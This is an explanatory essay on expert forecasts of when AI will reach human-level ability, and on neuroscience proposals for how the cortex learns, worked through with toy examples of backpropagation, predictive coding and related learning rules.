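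The summit's definition is close to AI Impacts' full automation of labour, and its organisers borrowed some of AI Impacts' wording. The main difference is that the summit's definition covers 90% of jobs rather than all of them. Leaving out the hardest tenth must bring the date forward, but probably not by the full 65 years that separate the two forecasts. LEAP's definition excludes physical work, yet its experts give a date 17 years later than the summit's. Part of that gap may arise because LEAP requires AI to perform every non-physical occupation at a high professional standard. One summit attendee, though, estimated that restricting the question to computer jobs would bring his or her dates forward by only one to three years. These groups would probably disagree even if they all used the same definition.

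### What moves a date

Forecasts as a whole have changed direction twice since 2023. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts 15 forecasts of when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting tools, includes its own forecast and Metaculus's, and concedes that this definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasters. From 2023 to early 2025, most of the forecasts moved earlier. During 2025, several forecasters, including the Metaculus community and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

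Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleague Eli Lifland both moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. They lead the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. FutureSearch attributes the 2026 change to the rapid progress of Anthropic's models. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but he is very unsure of the date. In January 2026, he gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195.

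Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, but he prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. He thinks AI is already clever enough for most office work, since it can answer questions in quantum physics that are harder than anything most office workers face. But it lacks reliability. It gets confused, makes things up, and doesn't keep track of its situation or act well on its own. His main evidence that these faults are shrinking comes from METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. That length has grown exponentially, and if that trend continues, AI would match people near the early end of his range.

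His median is later than that because he thinks several things might interrupt the trend. Training data is scarcer at the top of the human range than at the bottom. The supply of computing power may tighten around 2028. AI may also need a kind of continual learning on the job that writing notes to itself can't replace. He also puts some probability on dates after 2045 in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

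AI systems that do AI research could bring the date forward, but Alexander and Kokotajlo disagree about this speed-up. If AI systems become good researchers, there will be far more research talent but not necessarily more computers for running experiments. To Alexander, Kokotajlo's earlier dates seem to depend on a long argument that a shortage of computing power wouldn't slow the discovery of better methods. He can't entirely follow that argument, calls the question one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, and doubts that anyone else knows the answer. Evidence on how much AI researchers achieve with plenty of AI help and a fixed computing budget would presumably change both men's forecasts.

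LEAP's experts seem to disagree with both about how far to extend a trend. When the April 2026 survey opened, the best model on METR's chart could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave even odds of 8 hours by 2030. The first forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, but going from 3.4 hours to 8 over the next three or four years implies a doubling only every two and a half to three years or so. Unless they doubt that METR can keep measuring such long tasks, these experts expect the trend to hold until December and then slow abruptly. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, close to the December forecast with more than seven months to go.

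The panel has changed its forecasts only slightly. The institute asked the same people in mid-2025 and in spring 2026 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

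Other people think current trends won't lead to human-level intelligence however far they continue, because the present method lacks something essential. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in September 2026. If he is consistent, better scores from bigger LLMs shouldn't change his view much, but an LLM that did what he thinks the method can't do should. His position implies that human-level AI requires a better method, but it doesn't by itself give a date, since somebody could find that method next year or in fifty years.

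Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, is often counted among the sceptics too, because he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. That puts it in the mid-2030s, within two or three years of Alexander's median, so whether Karpathy seems sceptical depends on whose forecasts you compare his with.

Settling these arguments would only partly narrow the range of forecasts. Murphy and colleagues attributed 51% of the spread in LEAP's early forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty, so about half of the spread would remain even if every expert adopted the same central estimate. These figures come from questions about topics such as electricity use and test scores, and the uncertainty about AGI may well be greater.

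### Selection, incentives and herding

People who think AGI is decades away have less reason to make a career of AI safety, so the summit's 2033 date partly reflects who attends such events. Some critics on the Effective Altruism Forum added that the organisers invited people who already shared a particular outlook and gave them memos to read. The organisers accepted the point about invitations as fair for an event about threats to humanity's survival, but replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Nobody knows what date a less committed group with the same expertise would give.

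To check for selection bias, LEAP's organisers compared the experts who responded with those they had invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of invitees, while staff of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. When Murphy and colleagues gave less weight to the first group and more to the second, the overall results of the 2025 surveys barely changed. This reweighting can correct only for recorded traits, so the laboratory staff who declined may still think differently from those who accepted.

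The superforecasters are a useful check on the experts because they earned their places by forecasting geopolitical events, not by working on AI. Their AGI date, 2047, is three years earlier than the experts', which is hard to explain by the enthusiasm of people who chose to work on AI. But they read the same news as everyone else, and possibly the same experts, so their forecast may not be independent.

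Company leaders have an obvious motive to promise a lot, but there is little evidence that it shifts their dates. *The Economist*, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspected that some of the grandest claims "may be made with at least one eye on marketing". At the time, leaders of the top laboratories were predicting that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029. But Amodei moved his date later during 2025, which is hard to explain as marketing. LEAP's industry experts also gave much the same forecasts as its economists and policy specialists, although only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at the five best-known companies.

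A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* tried to judge from business plans whether executives were sincere. Anthropic projected revenue of $34.5 billion for 2027, about a seventh of Microsoft's, and the commenter expected something "far scarier" from a company that believed in AGI by then. This argument weakened in August 2026, when Reuters reported, from a single source, that Anthropic's revenue was already running at more than $65 billion a year. The projection turned out to be a poor forecast, so it is weak evidence of what the executives believed. Comparing their public dates with their private ones would be a better test, but outsiders can't do that.

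Forecasters also copy each other, sometimes openly. Alexander says that he defers to the AI Futures Project, and gives "cowardly Outside View reasons" as part of his case for the later dates, meaning that he gives some weight to sensible people's disagreement with him. This is reasonable for one person, but a reader who treats Kokotajlo, Lifland and Alexander as three independent sources is counting some of the same evidence more than once. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice organisation, found that all five groups of forecasters it examined had shortened their estimates in recent years, and that none seemed especially reliable. If the groups read each other's work, their shared shift is weaker evidence than five independent shifts would be.

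Forecasters who move together aren't necessarily copying one another, because they all see the same new models. But the swings may also show that some forecasters adjust too slowly. A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next spring already has a reason to choose it today, so nobody should be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. FutureSearch raises this problem about its own forecast and admits to having a fairly good idea of which way the next revision will go. That suggests some forecasters do adjust too slowly, though one forecaster's admission is hardly a measurement. LEAP may eventually provide one, since it shows panellists the group's results and records their individual forecasts before and after.

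## Where does the claim about the cortex come from?

People who think AI still lacks an essential method have to say where a better one might come from, and for decades a popular answer has been the cortex. The cortex looks much more useful to AI if it has only one way of learning. If it had separate ways of learning to see, speak and plan, anyone hoping to borrow from it would have to discover each one.

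### One procedure for everything?

Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University, found in the 1950s that nerve cells in the cortex form vertical columns. In 1978 he proposed that these small circuits do much the same kind of processing in every part of the neocortex. The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* quotes the claim that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". In this view, one area handles sight because it gets signals from the eyes, and another handles hearing because it gets signals from the ears. Working out what the circuit does in one area would therefore tell us a good deal about what it does everywhere.

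Mountcastle called the processing "qualitatively similar", which is a weaker claim than identical, and in that passage he wrote about how the circuits work, not how they learn. Two areas could process signals in the same way in the adult brain and still have developed by different rules. The idea that the cortex runs one general learning procedure is therefore a bolder hypothesis than his.

The most famous evidence for the bolder version comes from ferrets. Researchers operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the relay station that normally passes sound to the cortex. The auditory cortex then developed while receiving signals from the eyes. In a normal visual cortex, each cell responds best to lines at a particular angle, and cells that respond best to the same angle sit together, so the angles form a map. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory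 cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) examined whether the rewired auditory cortex would form a similar map.

The rewired auditory cortex did form a map of preferred angles, though a rougher one than in normal visual cortex. Individual cells preferred their own angle as strongly as cells in normal visual cortex do, but the map had only about a quarter as many pinwheels, the points around which all the preferred angles meet (1.1 per square millimetre, compared with 4.5). The long-range connections inside the rewired cortex had also changed, although nobody had operated on the cortex itself. They formed about 12 patches, as in visual cortex, whereas normal auditory cortex has about four. The samples were tiny, with four rewired ferrets and three normal ones in the comparison of maps. Still, the auditory cortex of two ordinary ferrets showed no response to the same images, so the rewiring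 clearly caused the response.

The ferrets could also use this cortex to see. *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), a sceptical review, describes a follow-up experiment in which researchers trained rewired ferrets to respond one way to lights and another way to sounds. The ferrets responded correctly to lights even when they had to rely mainly on the rewired pathway, and they lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. Rewired ferrets could also tell fine stripes from coarse ones, but not as well as ferrets using a normal visual pathway.

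The review mainly objects that an animal can detect a light without a map of angles, so the experiment doesn't show that the new map was useful to the animal. The experimenters themselves suggested a simpler explanation, that the main sensory areas already perform similar operations on whatever signals reach them. This fits Mountcastle's proposal well but covers only the senses. Nobody knows whether the same thing would have happened if the visual signals had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which has a different basic structure. A general learning procedure would also have to account for language and planning.

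Strokes around birth are harder for the hypothesis to explain. Most babies who have one are left with lifelong disabilities. If any patch of young cortex could learn any job, one might expect healthy cortex elsewhere to take over the lost job. Some of these children do develop normal language after damage to the left side of the brain, but they rely on the matching areas on the right, which also take part in language in healthy people. This counts against the strongest version of the hypothesis, but it doesn't rule out a shared procedure, because strokes often destroy wiring as well as cortex, and an area can't learn from signals it never receives.

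Nearly four decades after Mountcastle's proposal, neuroscientists still hadn't agreed on whether the cortex has a standard circuit at all.

Jeff Hawkins, who later founded the brain-research company Numenta, was much less cautious in *On Intelligence* (2004), a popular book he wrote with Sandra Blakeslee. He called Mountcastle's 1978 article "the Rosetta stone of neuroscience" and wrote that Mountcastle had concluded that every region of the cortex performs a "common algorithm". As The Information Philosopher points out, Mountcastle had said only that the processing was similar. The new word makes a big difference to an engineer, because you can write down an algorithm and run it on a computer. If the cortex runs a single algorithm, somebody could in principle program it.

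Hawkins said in the *Jeff Hawkins* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that the evidence for a common algorithm is overwhelming, though he acknowledged that some scientists find it hard to believe. He also said that people won't create fully intelligent machines "until we understand how the human brain works". In his view, engineers could still leave out some details of the brain, such as its living cells, and once they knew its principles they could decide which ones a machine needs.

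Even if Hawkins is right about the common algorithm, his conclusion about AI doesn't follow. If one procedure can learn to see, hear and talk, then general-purpose learning is possible, which is encouraging for anyone trying to invent it, whether or not they study neuroscience. To reach Hawkins's conclusion, you also have to believe that no other algorithm would work, or that people couldn't find one without first understanding the brain.

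### Legg's post of December 2009

Shane Legg believed that people could find one. In December 2009 he was working at University College London under the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, and he had learned far more neuroscience that year than ever before. He published his yearly review of his predictions as a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*.

He began with computing power. He had plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over the previous 50 years, and expected the trend to reach about 10^18 FLOP per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. A desktop PC with two good graphics cards could already do about 10^13. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back, and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. More computing power would still help people search for algorithms faster and get by with less efficient ones.

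Next he discussed reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards which actions to take. He thought the brain uses a version of temporal difference learning, a method machine-learning researchers already used. The learner keeps a running prediction of future reward and corrects it whenever events turn out better or worse than predicted, without waiting for the final result. Neuroscientists had evidence for three variants of this in the brain, and Legg expected them to work out which was right within a year or so. When he asked leading experts whether they would understand the brain's reinforcement learning within ten years, they told him they already had a pretty good idea of how it worked.

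He called the cortex the "really tough nut to crack" and found it hard to say how much real progress neuroscientists were making. They would soon have much more detailed wiring diagrams, but he didn't think these would explain much on their own. Watching the cortex at work would be more useful, but the tools for that were limited. Even with better tools, somebody would still have to work out from the observations what the cortex was doing. He suspected that, for at least the next five years, neuroscientists who studied the cortex wouldn't be much use to people building AGI.

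In his next sentence, Legg guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would produce models powerful enough to "essentially fill the role of cortex within an AGI", so he didn't think human-level AI would have to wait until somebody explained the cortex. He expected these models to be hierarchical, building complicated concepts out of simpler ones, and to learn how events unfold over time well enough to generate plausible continuations. Among the methods he listed was the deep belief network, an early kind of many-layered neural network.

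His other predictions from those months fit this reading. In *The Teenies*, a post about the coming decade, he wrote that by 2020 people would have a rough sketch of how the brain works but probably still wouldn't understand the cortex very well. So he expected a replacement for the cortex by about 2019, an understanding of the cortex after 2020, and human-level AI most probably in 2025. He also wasn't counting on copying a brain to get there. In the comments he guessed that computers would be fast enough to simulate something the size of a brain in 15 to 25 years, but that nobody would yet be able to scan one in enough detail for the simulation to work.

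Legg had also given a talk in London on 31 October 2009 that ended with a scenario for the early 2020s. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) lists its three assumptions: desktop computers would reach 10^15 FLOP per second, AI researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks, and scientists would understand the brain's reinforcement learning fairly well. The list doesn't include an explanation of the cortex. Legg concluded that many groups would be working on brain-like designs for AGI, and that the most promising would get access to the supercomputers of the day.

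Legg had already been predicting roughly human-level AI in 2025 for a decade when he made the argument about the cortex, so the date didn't come from this neuroscience, though the argument may have made him more confident in it. After his year of reading, 2025 was still his most likely date, but in 2009 he wrote down his probabilities more carefully. His mean was 2028, later than his mode of 2025, because he thought there was a real chance of an arrival in the 2030s. His 90% range was 2018 to 2036.

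### The curve behind the numbers

On 31 December 2011 Legg left his forecast unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". In a log-normal forecast, the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, so the wait itself is skewed towards late dates. Two numbers fix the curve: μ, which sets its centre, and σ, which sets its spread. The mode, median and mean of the wait are

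mode = e^(μ − σ²), median = e^μ, mean = e^(μ + σ²/2).

Counted from the start of 2012, Legg's mode is a wait of 13 years and his mean is a wait of 16. Dividing the mean by the mode removes μ:

16/13 = e^(3σ²/2), so σ² = (2/3) ln(16/13) ≈ 0.138 and σ ≈ 0.37.

The median wait is then 16/e^(0.069), or 14.9 years, which gives a 50% chance by about the beginning of 2027. That is close to the 2028 he now gives for minimal AGI. Multiplying the median wait by e^(1.28 × 0.37), or about 1.6, gives a 90% chance within 24 years, or by 2036.

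So the 2011 curve reaches 90% by 2036, the end of the range Legg gave in 2009. Most people would take a "90% range" to leave out 5% at each end, which on this curve would give about 2020 to 2039. Legg's range of 2018 to 2036 leaves out less than 1% at the early end and 10% at the late end. He had probably given the shortest range that contained 90% of his probability, which for this curve runs from about 2019 to 2037.

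The same year, an interviewer asked Legg by email when human-level machine intelligence would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. He answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. The table compares those answers with his log-normal forecast.

| Human-level AI by the start of | Log-normal forecast | Interview answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | under 1% | 10% |
| 2028 | 57% | 50% |
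| 2036 | 90% | about 73% |
| 2050 | over 99% | 90% |

Legg wasn't asked about 2036 in the interview, so the 73% comes from a log-normal curve through his answers for 2028 and 2050. The two forecasts have nearly the same middle but very different spreads. A log-normal curve fits the interview answers fairly well, but only with a σ of about 0.72, nearly twice that of the other forecast. The assumptions can't explain the wider spread. Both forecasts ruled out disasters, and the interviewer also told Legg to assume favourable political and economic conditions, which should have made very late dates less likely. Perhaps he hadn't noticed that, on a log-normal curve, a mean three years later than the mode leaves almost no chance of a date after 2050.

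Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, had complained about the range as soon as Legg published it. He asked whether other people as clever as Legg and as knowledgeable about AI and neuroscience would have "similarly clustered predictions". He thought they wouldn't, so Legg needed a good explanation of why they disagreed with him before he could be 90% confident in such a narrow range.

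Suppose Legg puts 90% of his probability between 2018 and 2036, and an equally well-informed colleague puts 30% there. If Legg has no reason to think his own judgement is better, he should give both views equal weight and lower his 90% to 60%, but he doesn't have to change his most likely date.

Legg replied that few people followed theoretical neuroscience, thought about how it might help AGI and also tracked computing power. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that this was "quite likely a selection bias". Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and neuroscience, who disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg wrote. He added that Tenenbaum approached the subject from cognitive science, which Legg considered shaky and speculative. When Shulman pressed him, Legg said he hadn't had a lot of exposure to it.

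Shulman had the stronger argument. Legg may have been right about cognitive science, but someone who knows little about a field can't use its supposed weakness to dismiss an expert's doubts. Twenty-six contributors to a volume on converging technologies, backed by the US National Science Foundation, had also given a median date decades later than Legg's, 2085, for AI functionally equivalent to the human brain. Legg's log-normal curve gives a date after 2085 about one chance in 100,000. When an interviewer asked him directly for 10%, 50% and 90% dates, his answers put only about 63% of his probability between 2018 and 2036, close to the 60% in the example above. That is roughly the sort of range Shulman's objection called for.

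### Three claims, three kinds of date

Legg and Hawkins both treated the cortex as central to the problem, but they made different claims about it, and confusing those claims can make a forecast wrong by decades.

Hawkins believes the necessity claim, that human-level AI can't be built until scientists explain how the cortex learns. He speaks more broadly of understanding the brain, but the neocortex is the part he studies most. If he is right, the chance of human-level AI by any given year can't be higher than the chance that scientists have explained how the cortex learns by then. A forecaster who thinks they have a 30% chance of doing so by 2040 must give human-level AI at most a 30% chance by then, and probably quite a bit less, since engineers would need time to turn the explanation into a machine.

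The claim that we must first understand how the cortex learns implies a late date for human-level AI only if neuroscience is slow, and Hawkins doesn't think it is. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that his laboratory had made a breakthrough about three years earlier, and that the remaining work needed time and effort but was no longer a big mystery. He acknowledged that most people would disagree.

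Legg's forecast rests on the substitute claim, that some system must do the cortex's job but needn't work the way the cortex does. Engineers could then succeed either by using an explanation of the cortex or by building a substitute without one. Suppose the same forecaster still gives neuroscience a 30% chance of explaining the cortex by 2040, and gives engineers a 60% chance of building a substitute by then without that explanation. If the two routes are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 72%. This raises the upper limit on her forecast from 30% to 72%.

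The substitute claim is hard to dispute but not very informative on its own, because almost by definition a machine with human-level abilities must do most of what the cortex does. Legg made it informative by adding a date. He guessed that machine learning would fill the cortex's role by about 2019. His most likely date for human-level AI was 2025, which left about six years to build the rest and make it all work together. Testing his forecast would depend much more on what learning machines can do than on progress in neuroscience.

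Legg also held the help claim, that understanding the brain, including the cortex, would bring human-level AI closer but isn't required for it. In the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he described neuroscience as a source of hints. People had often told him that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, and the discovery that the brain uses it suggested to him that they were wrong. As hints accumulate, he wrote, the range of designs known to include a working one "contracts exponentially". If each hint ruled out half the remaining designs, ten hints would leave about one in a thousand. This assumes that the hints are correct and that engineers wouldn't have ruled out the same designs by trying them.

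Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, argued for a similar approach in a talk the following year. According to *Singularity Summit speech by Demis Hassabis* (2010), he criticised traditional AI for ignoring the human brain, the only known example of high-level intelligence. He also criticised the big brain-simulation projects because they tended to reproduce the brain's wiring without explaining its functions. He wanted to combine the best of machine learning and neuroscience. Even Hawkins sometimes argues only that studying the brain is helpful, not that it is necessary, as when he calls it the fastest way to machine intelligence, which implies that there are slower ways.

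The help claim puts no limit on how early human-level AI could arrive. A forecaster who accepts it can start with the date she would expect if engineers learned nothing more from the brain, then subtract the years she thinks the hints will save. If she starts with 2045 and expects the hints to save five years, she forecasts 2040. If neuroscience then stalls completely, she goes back to 2045, whereas someone who holds the necessity claim would have to keep pushing the forecast back until the stall ended. Legg expected the hints to help but didn't estimate how many years they would save.

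## How does the cortex learn, as far as anyone knows?

Nobody has explained how the cortex learns, but neuroscientists have several detailed proposals, and in 2026 they published experiments relevant to two of them. Most are attempts to solve credit assignment, the problem of working out which connections should change, and by how much, to reduce an error. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired AI, compares this to working out which moves did most to win or lose a chess game.

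*Backpropagation and the brain* (Lillicrap, 2020) explains why credit assignment is hard. Most connections affect the result only through a chain of other neurons, since each connection directly affects only the next neuron, so it isn't obvious whether strengthening the connection would help or hurt.

### One update by backpropagation

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) compares learning rules using the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because it has injured an ear. The next time it sees the river, it should expect less sound and just as much smell.

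A toy network for the bear has three layers: an input neuron for the sight of the river, a hidden neuron, and two output neurons, one for sound and one for smell. Every connection has a strength of 1, and a neuron's activity is the activity it receives times the strength of the connection. Seeing the river sets the input neuron to 1, so the hidden neuron and both outputs are also at 1. The actual outcome was 0 for sound and 1 for smell. The error is the outcome minus the prediction, which is −1 for sound and 0 for smell.

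Backpropagation is the standard way to train such a network. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in 1986. In the forward phase the network makes its prediction. In the backward phase the computer passes the errors back through the layers, then changes each connection by

change = learning rate × activity of sending neuron × error of receiving neuron.

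To get the hidden neuron's error, the computer multiplies each output error by the strength of the connection leading to that output and adds the results: 1 × (−1) + 1 × 0 = −1. The table shows the update for a learning rate of 0.2.

| Connection | Change | New strength |
|---|---|---|
| Sight to hidden | 0.2 × 1 × (−1) = −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Hidden to sound | 0.2 × 1 × (−1) = −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Hidden to smell | 0.2 × 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 |

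When the bear next sees the river, the hidden neuron reaches 0.8. The sound prediction is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is better than before. But the smell prediction, which was correct, has fallen to 0.8. More updates would repair it, but a real bear might miss a salmon in the meantime.

### Why the cortex seems unable to do this

In 1989, Francis Crick, better known for his work on DNA, published his doubts that the brain learns by backpropagation. Many scientists still share those doubts, for reasons the bear's network illustrates.

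To find the hidden neuron's error, the computer used the strength of the connection from the hidden neuron to the sound neuron. Connections in the brain carry these signals only one way, so the error would have to return along a different connection with the same strength. If the return connection had a strength of −1, the hidden neuron's error would come out as +1 and its connection would change in the wrong direction. Whenever the forward connection changed, the return connection would have to change to match.

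The computer also keeps the two phases apart. It stores the hidden neuron's activity while it works out the errors, then uses the stored value in the update. The cortex has no obvious pause for this, because new sights and sounds keep arriving. Errors can also be negative, but a neuron can't fire fewer than zero times a second, so it would need some other way to signal a negative error, such as firing below its usual rate.

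*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review of learning in brains and machines, lists another problem. Backpropagation depends on how much a neuron's output would change if its input changed slightly, and that isn't well defined for real neurons because they fire in all-or-nothing spikes.

These objections are serious but probably not fatal. For example, Song and colleagues point out that forward and return connections that start equal stay equal if the same local rule changes both, and that credit assignment doesn't generally need an exact match.

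### Settling before learning

In predictive coding, neurons adjust their activity before any connection changes. Some neurons represent what is happening, and others represent errors, the differences between a neuron's activity and the activity its neighbours predict for it. Once the outcome is known, the activities shift until the sum of the squared errors is as small as possible. Each connection then changes by the same formula as above, but with the new activities and errors, all of which are available at the connection.

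In the bear's network, the outcome fixes the sound neuron at 0 and the smell neuron at 1, while the sight of the river still predicts 1 for the hidden neuron. If the hidden neuron's activity is h, the quantity to minimise is

(h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)².

The best value of h is the average of 1, 0 and 1, so h falls to 2/3. This leaves errors of −1/3 at the hidden neuron, −2/3 at the sound neuron and +1/3 at the smell neuron. The positive error strengthens the connection to the smell neuron, and this makes up for most of the drop in the hidden neuron's activity.

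With a learning rate of 0.2, the next predictions are 0.85 for sound and 0.97 for smell. Those steps are smaller than backpropagation's, so a fairer comparison uses a learning rate high enough to lower the sound prediction to the same 0.64. The smell prediction then falls to 0.92, compared with 0.80 under backpropagation.

Song and colleagues call this order of events prospective configuration, because the neurons move towards the activity they will have after learning. Several kinds of network follow this principle, including predictive coding networks if they have time to settle. If the neurons adjust for only the first few steps, the connections change just as they would under backpropagation. Many researchers have therefore treated predictive coding as a way for the brain to do backpropagation, but Song and colleagues think it does something better.

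The main evidence for predictive coding comes from experiments in which researchers let an animal get used to a pattern, change the pattern, and look for neurons that respond to the mismatch. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) cites such responses in humans, other primates, mice and birds, and identifies cells in the cortex's upper layers as the likely error neurons.

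But neurons also respond less and less to anything that keeps repeating. *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (Jang, Flores and colleagues, 2026) argues that this effect, combined with a different learning rule, can explain the weaker response to expected events without any error neurons. A better test would be to track the supposed error neurons throughout learning and then silence them. If they didn't become quieter as the animal's predictions improved, or if the animal learned just as well without them, that would be strong evidence against predictive coding.

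The best evidence for prospective configuration comes from an earlier experiment on human movement. Participants moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it off course, one way on a blue background and the other way on a red one. After a period without pushes, some participants had a single test trial that combined the red background with the push they had learned to associate with blue. This trial changed how they responded to blue, which shouldn't happen if people learn only about the colour in front of them. The change was larger than the one produced by a trial with a blue background and the wrong push.

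Song and colleagues simulated the experiment with a small network that had a hidden neuron for each situation. Under prospective configuration, the familiar push reactivated the "blue" hidden neuron before any connection changed, so the network also learned something about blue, which it didn't do when trained by backpropagation.

This is a good match, but indirect evidence. The experimenters had already explained the result with a statistical model of how people infer which situation they are in. The result suggests that people make this inference before they learn, but it doesn't show that neurons do so by settling in the way Song and colleagues describe. To test that, somebody would have to record from the same neurons just after a surprising outcome and again once the animal had learned. If the early activity didn't already resemble the later pattern, prospective configuration would be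 wrong, at least for those neurons.

Song and colleagues also report that their networks learned faster than networks trained with backpropagation when updating after every example, and forgot less when alternating between two sets of clothing pictures. Animals have to learn from one experience at a time and switch between tasks, so evolution might have favoured a learning rule like theirs, but these simulations can't show that it did.

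### Prediction, then outcome

Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist at the University of California, Davis, thinks the cortex doesn't need error neurons at all. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, proposes that the same neurons first represent a prediction and then, a moment later, the outcome. The error is the change in their activity. Jang and colleagues, who include O'Reilly, give the learning rule as

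change in strength = x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻,

where x is the activity of the sending neuron and y that of the receiving neuron. The minus signs mark activity during the prediction and the plus signs activity during the outcome. A learning rate would again set the size of the step.

Suppose the bear's hidden neuron and sound neuron excite each other. When no sound arrives, the sound neuron goes quiet and the hidden neuron receives less excitation, so its activity drops from 1 to, say, 0.8. The input neuron stays at 1 because the river is still in view. The connection between the input and hidden neurons changes by 1 × 0.8 − 1 × 1 = −0.2. It weakens, as it did under backpropagation, but no neuron has to fire at a negative rate.

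O'Reilly's theory does need separate phases, and he thinks the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, provides them. Some of its cells receive many ordinary connections from higher areas of the cortex, which together produce a prediction. The same cells receive a few very strong connections from lower areas. These fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds, briefly replacing the prediction with a signal of what actually happened. The thalamus sends both the prediction and the outcome back to the cortex.

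Jang and colleagues tested the learning rule in slices of mouse hippocampus, a structure next to the neocortex that is important for memory. They stimulated the fibres leading to a neuron while driving the neuron itself with an electric current. Activity in the first 100 milliseconds stood for the prediction, and activity in the next 100 for the outcome. They repeated the pattern ten times and, half an hour later, measured how strongly the neuron responded to a test pulse.

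| First 100 ms | Next 100 ms | Neurons | Response later (before = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 pulses a second | 50 pulses a second | 12 | 142% |
| 50 | 25 | 18 | 73% |
| 25 | 25 | 12 | 112% |
| 50 | 50 | 11 | 109% |

The rising pattern strengthened the connections and the falling pattern weakened them, although both contained the same total activity. This difference is difficult to explain with ordinary Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen when the neurons on both sides are active together. Under a Hebbian rule, the steady fast pattern should also have strengthened the connections most, but it produced no clear change.

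The difference between rising and falling activity looks solid, since the two averages are nearly four standard errors apart. The difference between rising and steady fast activity is less certain, because the 33-point gap is a little under two standard errors and could still be due to chance. More importantly, the neurons came from the hippocampus and the researchers imposed every pattern with electrodes, so the slice itself made no predictions or errors. Jang and colleagues call the experiment an "important first step".

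The obvious next step is to repeat this experiment in the neocortex. If steady fast activity clearly strengthened connections there, or if rising and falling activity had the same effect, O'Reilly's rule would be wrong for the part of the brain he wants to explain. Experiments could also test the chemistry he proposes, in which an enzyme that strengthens connections responds to activity faster than a competing enzyme that weakens them. The balance between the two would then depend on whether activity is rising or falling. Nobody has yet shown that their speeds differ in this way.

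### Teaching signals in dendrites

A cortical neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites. In the large pyramidal cells of the cortex, some dendrites sit near the cell body and others reach up towards the surface of the brain. Several theories use this shape to keep two kinds of signal apart. Ordinary input arrives on one set of branches and a teaching signal arrives on the other. A typical rule is

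change in strength = learning rate × input activity × (actual activity − activity expected from the ordinary input alone).

The rule uses only information available inside one cell. If the ordinary input would set the bear's hidden neuron's activity to 1 and a teaching signal lowers it to 0.8, the difference is −0.2 and the connection from the input neuron weakens.

The strongest experiment on this idea appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* (2026) describes how Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and their colleagues got round an obstacle. In normal behaviour, nobody knows whether a given neuron should fire more or less to improve the result, or therefore what a correct teaching signal for it would look like.

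The researchers therefore designed a task in which they knew how the activity of specific neurons had to change. They connected eight to ten neurons in each mouse's brain to a visual display. To earn a sugary reward, the mouse had to increase the activity of some of these neurons and reduce the activity of the others. The mice learned to do this within a week. Meanwhile, the researchers used a microscope to watch activity in the neurons' dendrites and cell bodies.

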